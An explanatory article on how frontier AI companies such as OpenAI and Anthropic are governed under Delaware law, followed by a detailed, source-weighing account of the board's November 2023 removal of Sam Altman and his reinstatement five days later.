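# Governance crises at frontier AI companies and the concentration of AI development

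## Who controls a company that builds AI

A frontier AI company, or lab, trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main ones in the United States and Britain are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Few organisations can train such models, because doing so takes billions of dollars' worth of chips and data centres. The people in charge of those few therefore hold a good deal of power over a technology that several of them have publicly called dangerous. Corporate governance is the rules that determine who those people are, what goals they must pursue and who can overrule them.

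In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who got his job back within five days. OpenAI has since changed its legal form, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public on terms that leave most of the control with others. These events are hard to follow without some knowledge of company law, mostly that of Delaware, the US state where both companies, like many other American companies, are incorporated.

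### What a board does

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Directors don't have to own shares or work at the company. They leave daily operations to officers, led by the chief executive, and make the major decisions themselves. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its company law, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's responsibilities. Shareholders ordinarily don't vote on these decisions, so if they want to remove the chief executive, they have to persuade the directors or replace them.

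A board can move quickly. Unless the company's own documents demand more, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, then, four make a quorum and three of those four can bind the company. (Acting without a meeting is harder: every director has to consent in writing.)

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year and with one vote per share. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* rules set plurality voting as the default, so the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority. Holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director without giving a reason. A common exception is a company with a staggered board, where only some of the seats are up for election each year. By default, its shareholders can remove a director only for cause, and if the terms run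 for three years, a new majority owner needs two annual elections to replace most of the board.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Care means making informed decisions, and loyalty means acting in good faith for the company's interests, or for the charity's purpose if it is a charity, rather than for their own interests.

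Judges enforce the duty of loyalty much more strictly than the duty of care. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision that the board made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, provided that most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it. Directors generally breach the duty of care only if they were grossly negligent. Even then, the company's charter (its founding document, formally the certificate of incorporation) may spare them from paying damages, though it cannot do so for disloyalty.

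So the law regulates whom a director works for much more than the quality of the director's decisions. A board that dismisses a successful chief executive for a poor reason has probably broken no rule. For an AI company, the important legal fact is whom or what its directors must be loyal to, which depends on the type of company.

### Votes without ownership

An ordinary share combines a claim on the company's profits with a vote. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* provisions let a company separate the two by issuing several share classes, each with full, limited or no voting rights. If a founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each and the public holds 90 with one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, but only a tenth of the economic stake. Meta and Alphabet both have a share class with ten votes per share.

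A charter can go further and give one class the right to elect particular directors. Only that class can remove those directors without cause, however many shares others hold. Anthropic uses both devices. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a single Class F share gives the seven co-founders, acting through their own company, 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elect most of the board. Neither share carries economic rights, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The public buys Class A shares, which carry a claim on profits and together have 49.9% of the general vote.

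Supporters of such arrangements usually argue that they protect a long-term aim from investors who want their money sooner, while critics usually argue that they protect mistakes equally well. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic told investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. It also notes that many visionary chief executives have ignored their investors and come to regret it.

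### OpenAI's founders and the board without investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders included Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

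A nonprofit has no owners, issues no shares and pays no dividends. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. If it has voting members, they elect the board; otherwise the sitting directors usually choose their own successors. Because there are no shareholders to object when directors neglect the charitable purpose, enforcing it falls mainly to the state's attorney general.

The founders wanted this because, as they said at the outset, researchers with no financial obligations could concentrate on what was good for people. Their worry about the alternative is clearest in the 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of OpenAI's later change of form, quotes the motive, which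 was a fear among OpenAI's leaders that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It is hard to imagine a board elected by investors keeping that promise, because the investors could vote out directors who handed their company's advantage to a rival.

As a charity, OpenAI could ask for gifts but could not sell investors a stake, and compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) was becoming very expensive. In 2019 it therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary, with the nonprofit as the controlling parent. The nonprofit's directors owe their duty to the charity's purpose, even when making commercial decisions.

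OpenAI called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. The term, which has no legal standing, describes a company whose investors have agreed to a limit on their returns. OpenAI set the limit for its first investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap was meant for a future in which AGI arrived and made extremely large amounts of money, and it would have had little effect on investors otherwise.

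Control mattered more than the cap. The subsidiary, which OpenAI (2025) describes as a limited liability company, had no board elected by investors. The nonprofit had what Not For Private Gain calls "full management control", meaning that its directors ran the business themselves and owed their duty to the mission in doing so. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on matters where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. The nonprofit also kept the right to govern AGI, and the rights of Microsoft, the largest investor, to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. Yet by Not For Private Gain's account, which relies on press reports from 2023, the nonprofit's own equity was only about 2%. This was an extreme case of votes without ownership, in which a charity rather than a founder held the votes.

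On paper this gave the founders what they wanted, but it had two weaknesses. First, nobody outside could vote the directors out, so much depended on the judgement of a few people. Second, the directors had the legal right to decide (formal authority) but not necessarily the ability to make a decision hold (real authority), because they did not supply the money or the compute, or write the software. The events of November 2023 tested whether they had real authority.

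### The public benefit corporation

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation (PBC), the legal form Anthropic also uses. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group.

A PBC is a for-profit company with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. What differs is the directors' task. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. How much weight each of these gets is up to them. A director meets the duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", which is about as low a bar as a lawyer could write while still having one.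 (OpenAI Group has a stricter rule for safety and security decisions, where its directors may consider only the mission.)

When an ordinary Delaware company puts itself up for sale, its directors generally have to get the best price they can under the *Revlon* standard, named after a 1986 case. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a Delaware judge refused in July 2026 to apply that standard to the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), because the statute obliges them to weigh more than price. The decision was the first of its kind. If it stands, a PBC's board has some room to turn down the highest bidder for the sake of its mission.

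Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) law does much less to force a reluctant board to pursue the mission. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue, since the directors owe them no duty. Only shareholders can sue over how the board balances competing interests, and only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 as $852 billion, so a 2% stake would be worth about $17 billion. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is $2 million of shares if that is less than 2%. A listing therefore allows thousands more shareholders to sue, although they would still have to show that the directors failed to meet the low standard described above. The Delaware Code also requires a PBC to report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the company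 need not publish the report unless its own rules require it.

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) answer to its shareholders, but they may legally put other people first. Whether they do depends on who appoints them.

### The companies compared

Only the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Not For Private Gain found in the corporate filings that shareholders can also remove directors with two-thirds of their votes, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. A public offering might change this arrangement, and Not For Private Gain (2026) asks OpenAI to confirm that the special class of stock that carries the Foundation's powers will survive a listing. OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering in June 2026 without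 fixing a date.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders' votes decide the other three seats. The trust can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, only through the directors it elects. Because one holder elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that this exempts it from some of the usual requirements, such as having an independent committee to nominate directors.

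Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind have no foundation or trust above them. A founder's votes, or a parent company's, do the work instead.

The table is current as of late November 2026. The formal answer in the fourth column is nearly always "the board". This is accurate but not very informative, so the fourth column is best read together with the third.

| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Listed? |
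|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation (OpenAI Group) under a nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) | The Foundation appoints every director | OpenAI Group's board | No; filed confidentially in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the founders' 50.1% of the general vote decides the other three | The board; the trust can act only by changing directors | Yes, since November 2026 |
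| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding a majority of the votes | The board, whose members Zuckerberg, himself the chief executive, can replace | Yes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | SpaceX's shareholders, with Elon Musk in control of the vote | In practice nobody against Musk's wishes | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes | Alphabet's management, which answers to Alphabet's board | Yes, through Alphabet |

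## Why OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been candid with the directors but giving no example. The details emerged over the next two and a half years, many of them only when former directors and executives testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. This evidence supports the board's explanation better than the more dramatic theories that circulated at the time. It also suggests that the board's own inquiry was superficial.

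### Four votes out of six

The board of the controlling nonprofit had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three were outsiders who held no equity. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Sutskever sided with the outsiders, giving them a majority of four votes.

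OpenAI's bylaws, dated January 2016, let a majority of the directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Under Delaware's default rule, every director must consent in writing, so the four directors would have had to call a meeting, which would probably have alerted Altman and Brockman.

The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so removing the chief executive would have taken five votes, not four. Three members left during the year for unrelated reasons: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, who works for Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Their seats were still empty in November.

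In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, though he objected to the word "planning" because it hadn't seemed feasible until the board departures. Press accounts of his later trial testimony differ on how he spent that year. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a year of collecting evidence, while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes a year of thinking about his concerns. Bloomberg Government's version fits the deposition better, since Sutskever said there that he put the evidence together after the outside directors asked for it. In either case, the timing of the removal seems to have depended more on the vacant board seats than on anything that happened in November, which counts against any explanation that requires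 a sudden trigger.

The four directors told Altman he was being removed on a video call at about noon in San Francisco, with five to ten minutes' notice. Sutskever told Brockman in another call within half an hour, and the public announcement followed about half an hour later. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors removed Brockman as chairman and announced that he would stay in his job, reporting to the new chief executive, but he resigned within hours.

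### The reason the board gave

OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The company said this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities, and that the directors no longer had confidence in him. The announcement did not mention any product, deal or dangerous model.

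For this board, the chief executive's lack of candor was a serious complaint in its own right. The outside directors had other jobs and didn't see the company's daily work, so most of what they knew came from the chief executive they were supposed to supervise. In video testimony at the 2026 trial, reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said she had thought the nonprofit structure was well designed to resist investors. But it depended on management keeping the board informed, and "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

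The law didn't require a better reason, either. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly fire a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission, and that the board shouldn't accept incomplete or unreliable information from one. He estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 for his work on the case. More importantly, he assumed the facts Musk's side gave him, so his opinion bears only on whether the board's reason would be sufficient if true.

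The day after the removal, OpenAI's management circulated an internal memo to reassure staff. In it, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance and attributed it to a breakdown in communication. The memo didn't clear Altman, though many people thought it did. The directors had never accused him of malfeasance. They had said he was "not consistently candid," which management could describe, roughly, as a breakdown in communication. Lightcap was also not a neutral judge of the board's motives, since he had no part in the vote and was among the executives pressing for a new board that weekend.

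### The charges and Altman's replies

Altman gave a general response to the accusations below at the trial, where he refused to concede that the board had dismissed him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, adding that he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He or OpenAI has said more about a few of these accusations.

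The most serious charge against Altman is that he misreported safety approvals. OpenAI had an internal panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review new models before release. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman once falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the panel. Sutskever gave the board the same account in 2023 about GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of the model behind ChatGPT. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review.

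The evidence for Molo's version is much weaker than the evidence for Murati's. Murati's claim about what Altman told her is first-hand and was made under oath, but there is little evidence of what happened to the model. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the panel had reviewed the model, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had supposedly misreported.

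Another safety complaint doesn't depend on Murati. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described it in the New Yorker in April 2026, in a passage that the blogger Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before a required safety review was complete. McCauley heard about it from an employee who took her aside as she left a board meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the requirement "just was kind of completely ignored". Microsoft made the release, so the complaint against Altman is that he had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Toner had made the broader accusation in a May 2024 interview, saying that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had.

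In the same interview Toner said that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies under OpenAI's name. He did own it, though OpenAI changed the arrangement in 2024, saying that it had been temporary and that Altman had never had a financial interest in the fund. This reasonably answers the suspicion that he was profiting from the fund, but not the complaint that he hadn't told the directors. They needed to know because they couldn't apply OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rule to a stake they hadn't heard of. At the trial Molo attacked the many dealings between OpenAI and companies in which Altman had invested. Altman replied that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had stepped aside from transactions where appropriate.

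Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch through social media and that she was used to the board not being told things, the Daily Journal reported. Zilis, who was a director at the time but not at the vote a year later, similarly said that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening without any communication to it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony alone might not carry much weight, but it agrees with Toner's.

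Altman said in 2024 that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, built on technology already available to developers, and few people there expected it to become so popular. This reasonably excuses not treating the launch as a matter for the board. The launch was also a year old by the time of the vote, so it makes more sense as part of a pattern than as a cause on its own.

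The more recent quarrel was over a paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with the caution of its rival Anthropic. Altman wanted her off the board for it. Sutskever testified that writing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and that he had at one point supported asking her to leave. The directors objected to Altman's method. Toner said in 2024 that he had lied to other directors to push her out. People who took the board's side told reporters that he had led some directors to believe that others already agreed to her removal, and that the directors discovered this by comparing notes. People who took Altman's side conceded that he had been clumsy but denied that he had tried to manipulate anyone.

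These conversations were private, so outsiders can't settle who is right. But the seat clearly mattered, because if the board had replaced Toner with someone friendlier to Altman, his opponents would have had only three of six votes.

### The Sutskever memo

Toner testified that one starting point for the removal was Sutskever confiding his own worries (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). After some discussion, the outside directors asked him for screenshots to support his claims. Sutskever thinks the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He responded with a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. He recommended dismissing Altman.

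Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outsiders, in a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He also wrote a memo about Brockman. The New Yorker's reporters put the material at about 70 pages, perhaps because they counted both memos.

The examples from the memo discussed in the deposition are mostly about management rather than runaway AI. Altman had told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, conflicting things about how the company would run. Years earlier, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had demanded to take charge of all research and to have Brockman fired, and Altman had neither accepted nor refused. Sutskever also alleged that Altman had subtly retaliated against Murati after she gave him critical feedback.

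Murati similarly testified that she was concerned about Altman telling one person one thing and the next person the opposite. She described him as "creating chaos" and at times deceiving her. Fortune (2024) had earlier cited a New York Times report that the board relied partly on her criticism. When Molo listed Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley as people who had testified that Altman lied to them or misled them, Altman answered that he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree.

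A serious weakness of the memo is that so much of it came from one person. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and that he believed what she told him. For example, she told him that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Lightcap, and Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. Zvi notes that Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, disputes the New Yorker's account of that departure.

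Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to speak to several named employees, but he could not confirm that they had spoken to any of them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the employees himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him. Sutskever, who voted for the removal, now thinks that second-hand knowledge calls for further investigation, that the process was rushed, and that the board was inexperienced. But he didn't withdraw the accusations, and he said he had learned no facts since then that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo affair.

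### How far the accounts confirm one another

Much of what has been published about the removal comes from the same few people, so the number of accounts overstates the amount of evidence. A charge from the memo, for example, isn't better established because a book repeats it. In 2025, Keach Hagey covered the removal in the Wall Street Journal and in her biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, and Karen Hao covered it in *Empire of AI*. Both interviewed insiders, many of whom had taken a side.

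The deposition provided a small test of Hagey's reporting, because OpenAI's lawyer read two of her claims to Sutskever, who said he had never spoken to her. He confirmed that he had been waiting for the balance of the board to change. Hagey also claimed that he had expected the staff to cheer, but he said he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. On these two claims, she was about as accurate as one would expect from good second-hand reporting.

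Farrow and Marantz had more to go on. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes Farrow as saying that they interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents related to a close colleague of Altman's. Tech Brew identifies that material as notes that Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. Amodei left in 2020, so his notes can't derive from Murati's screenshots of 2023, and they describe similar conduct. In one episode, Altman denied that a deal with Microsoft contained a clause letting Microsoft block OpenAI from mergers, and Amodei had to read the clause aloud to him. (Altman says that he doesn't remember this.)

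Amodei was already in conflict with Altman when he wrote the notes, and he now runs one of OpenAI's chief rivals. The notes are still useful for judging whether there was a pattern of deception, but they can't explain why the board acted when it did. The memos' claims are allegations, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

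Sworn testimony deserves more weight than interviews, because witnesses who lie risk prosecution and the other side's lawyers can question them. The newsletter Sources reported that the court unsealed partial depositions of most of the main figures before the trial. At the trial, in which Musk wanted Altman removed from his job, the jury saw Murati, Toner and McCauley on recorded video, and saw only part of McCauley's.

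The witnesses had interests too. Toner and McCauley were defending the most criticised decision of their careers, and Murati and Sutskever have each founded an AI company since leaving OpenAI. But Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, so confirming the accusations against Altman was, if anything, against his financial interest. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, which makes it hard to dismiss her as part of a campaign against him.

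The investigation into Altman's removal has settled very little. Altman agreed to it when he returned, and the new board, chaired by the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the lawyers had attributed the removal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. They had also found that the old board acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

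WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal is compatible with the old board having had good reason to dismiss him, because hardly anything a chief executive does, short of a crime, obliges a board to do so. WilmerHale had access to internal documents and no stake in the original quarrel, but OpenAI published only a summary, and no written report has come out. Altman told the New Yorker that he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie".

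Nobody outside can check what the lawyers looked at or how they weighed it, but Zvi's conclusion that the investigation was "mostly fake" may go too far. Sutskever testified that the lawyers interviewed him and that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or of Larry Summers, the economist who joined the new board with Taylor, although by then he was too removed from the process to judge its quality.

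### Rival explanations

On 22 November 2023, the day Altman got his job back, news outlets reported that researchers had warned the board about Q*, a secret project to improve AI's logical and mathematical reasoning. The system could reportedly do grade-school mathematics, and the implication was that this had frightened the directors into removing Altman. In her first long interview after the events, Toner rejected that explanation and blamed Altman's dishonesty (Fortune, 2024). She may have had reason to play down Q*, since the board would look foolish if it had panicked over school arithmetic. But the removal can be explained without Q*, because Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year and says the opportunity came when directors left the board.

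There is more evidence for the theory that the board objected to the pace of commercialisation. Some reporters wrote at the time that opposition to Altman's strategy came to a head at a developer conference on 6 November, where he announced customised versions of ChatGPT. He was also seeking billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a chip company, and Sutskever and his allies disliked his use of OpenAI's name to do it. After she left the board, Toner wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (quoted in Robison, 2023). OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review gives the same account on this point, although the two sides agreed on little else. Disagreement about commerce probably made the directors less forgiving, but there is no good evidence that they would have dismissed a chief executive who pursued the same strategy and told them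 about it.

There was personal rivalry. Altman reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, shortly before Sutskever helped to remove him, and was trying to get rid of Toner at about the same time. In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer brought up Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and her connections through it to people at Anthropic. One or two days after the removal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive of the idea, which he hated.

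Rivalry still doesn't explain the vote very well. Sutskever had wanted to remove Altman since well before October. The merger talks were extremely brief, and Sutskever didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had started them, so they are weak evidence of why the board had acted on the Friday. The removal also needed all four votes, and no comparable grudge is on record for McCauley or D'Angelo. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran a chatbot service that competed in some ways with OpenAI's products, but he stayed on the board that took Altman back.

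The remaining explanations are safety and trust, which are harder to separate than the public debate suggests. Nobody has identified a model that the directors considered too dangerous and that Altman insisted on releasing. Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in as interim chief executive two days after the removal, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. But several of the things that Altman allegedly misreported were safety reviews, and the directors' job was to make sure that OpenAI developed AI for everyone's benefit. Even small breaches of trust could therefore worry them because of what was at stake. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

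Loss of trust is the best-supported explanation, and safety was one of the main reasons it mattered. Toner gave a similar account at the trial, describing a pattern of behaviour concerning honesty and resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause". This explanation is plausible, but it was very hard to defend in public because each incident looks minor or disputable by itself and the directors published none of them. Even Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots, pressed the directors that weekend for a fuller justification.

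## Why the removal was reversed within five days

Nobody outside OpenAI's board could legally overturn its decision to remove Altman. With no shareholders to vote them out, the four remaining directors would lose their seats only if they resigned. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computers, on investors for money and on about 770 employees for their work, and the directors couldn't make any of them carry on as before.

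### Friday 17 November

The directors told almost nobody in advance. *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, a list Zvi compiled while events were still unfolding, reports that Murati heard on Thursday night and Microsoft got one minute's notice. The other investors had no warning.

Microsoft had the most obvious means of making the decision fail. It had invested $10 billion that January, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that much of this was believed to be credits for Microsoft's cloud computers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. It is unclear whether Microsoft threatened anything like this that weekend, and Zvi wrote at the time that outsiders didn't know what leverage it had used.

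The staff were also a problem for the board. Sutskever defended the removal at a staff meeting, where he rejected the word "coup" and said the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. When someone asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company, he conceded that there was "a not ideal element to it". McCauley testified that the directors were meanwhile hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice). Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and two other senior researchers resigned after Brockman did.

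### The weekend

By Saturday several investors, including Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Microsoft, were reportedly trying to get Altman back. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares, many of them from employees, at a valuation of $86 billion. The sale was a few weeks from closing, and the removal put it in doubt. Some investors considered writing down their stakes to zero. Altman and Brockman were also planning a new company, and prominent investors expressed interest in funding it.

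Altman's side gave the directors until 5pm on Saturday to resign, then extended the deadline to 5pm on Sunday. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to go but let both deadlines pass. According to press reports that Zvi collected, the talks stalled over who would replace them and whether they would have to issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. That statement would have been legally risky because the directors had just announced that he hadn't been candid with them.

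The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever confirmed the exchange in his deposition and said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these weren't among them. Toner had a legal point, since the directors owed their duty to the mission and not to the company's survival. But her answer was a terrible thing to say to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company, and the staff soon quoted it back at the board.

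To keep OpenAI running without Altman, the directors considered merging it with Anthropic, with Dario Amodei as chief executive. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, quotes Toner's testimony that this was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever said in his deposition that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement", as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* claims that the testimony shows "just how close" the companies came to merging. That seems exaggerated, since press reports from the time say that Amodei turned the board down. A merger would have given the directors a management team that took safety seriously, but OpenAI's staff would still have had to agree to work for it.

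The directors had also chosen an interim chief executive, Mira Murati, who didn't support their decision. She was planning to rehire Altman, and on Sunday he came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate his return after she and other executives invited him. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediated. In a text exchange that became a trial exhibit, Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). Only weeks earlier, she had supplied most of the evidence against him. Field (2026) writes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati's documents "mostly confuse her own story".

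That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. At least two other technology executives had reportedly turned down the job. Shear promised an investigation into the removal and said he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Dozens of employees announced their resignations even though this support should have reassured anyone who feared that the directors wanted to shut the business down.

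### Monday 20 November

Shortly before midnight on Sunday, San Francisco time, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, "together with colleagues", to lead a new AI research group. In the same post, he said that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear. Microsoft would therefore keep either OpenAI as a partner or the people who had made it valuable. Microsoft's share price, which had fallen on Friday's news, rose to a record.

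Microsoft's offer made it much easier for staff to leave. Before it, anyone who resigned in protest would have had to bet on a start-up that didn't yet exist or apply to a competitor. Microsoft had plenty of chips and money, and rights to much of OpenAI's technology. The offer also undermined Toner's argument about the mission. If OpenAI were destroyed and the staff moved to Microsoft together, their work would continue at an ordinary company with no charitable purpose and no board like OpenAI's.

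The staff published their letter on Monday. Zvi reproduces its text, in which the signatories called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI and said the board had never provided written evidence for its allegations "despite many requests for specific facts". They said they might resign and join Microsoft, which had assured them it had a position for every employee. They would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstated Altman and Brockman.

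Accounts of the letter give different numbers of signatures. Zvi reports 505 out of 770 employees, and a later claim of about 650. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports roughly 738, and most histories give 745. These are probably counts of the same list at different times, since people kept signing after the letter appeared. The share of staff who signed would then have risen from about 66% to 97%.

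Sutskever was the twelfth name on the list. Early that morning he had posted that he deeply regretted his participation in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so the other three still had a legal majority without him. But he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and the only one its researchers regarded as a leader in their field. Almost nobody at the company would work for the other three.

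### The settlement

The two sides reached a deal on the night of 21 to 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman came back with him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Larry Summers joined him on an interim board with Taylor as chair.

The directors won concessions in return for reinstating Altman. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct, and D'Angelo kept his seat although the staff had demanded that every director resign. These concessions suggest that the board still had some power, because the directors could refuse to resign and nobody could quickly force them out. If they had refused, Altman could have rebuilt his team at Microsoft, but he could not have returned to run OpenAI.

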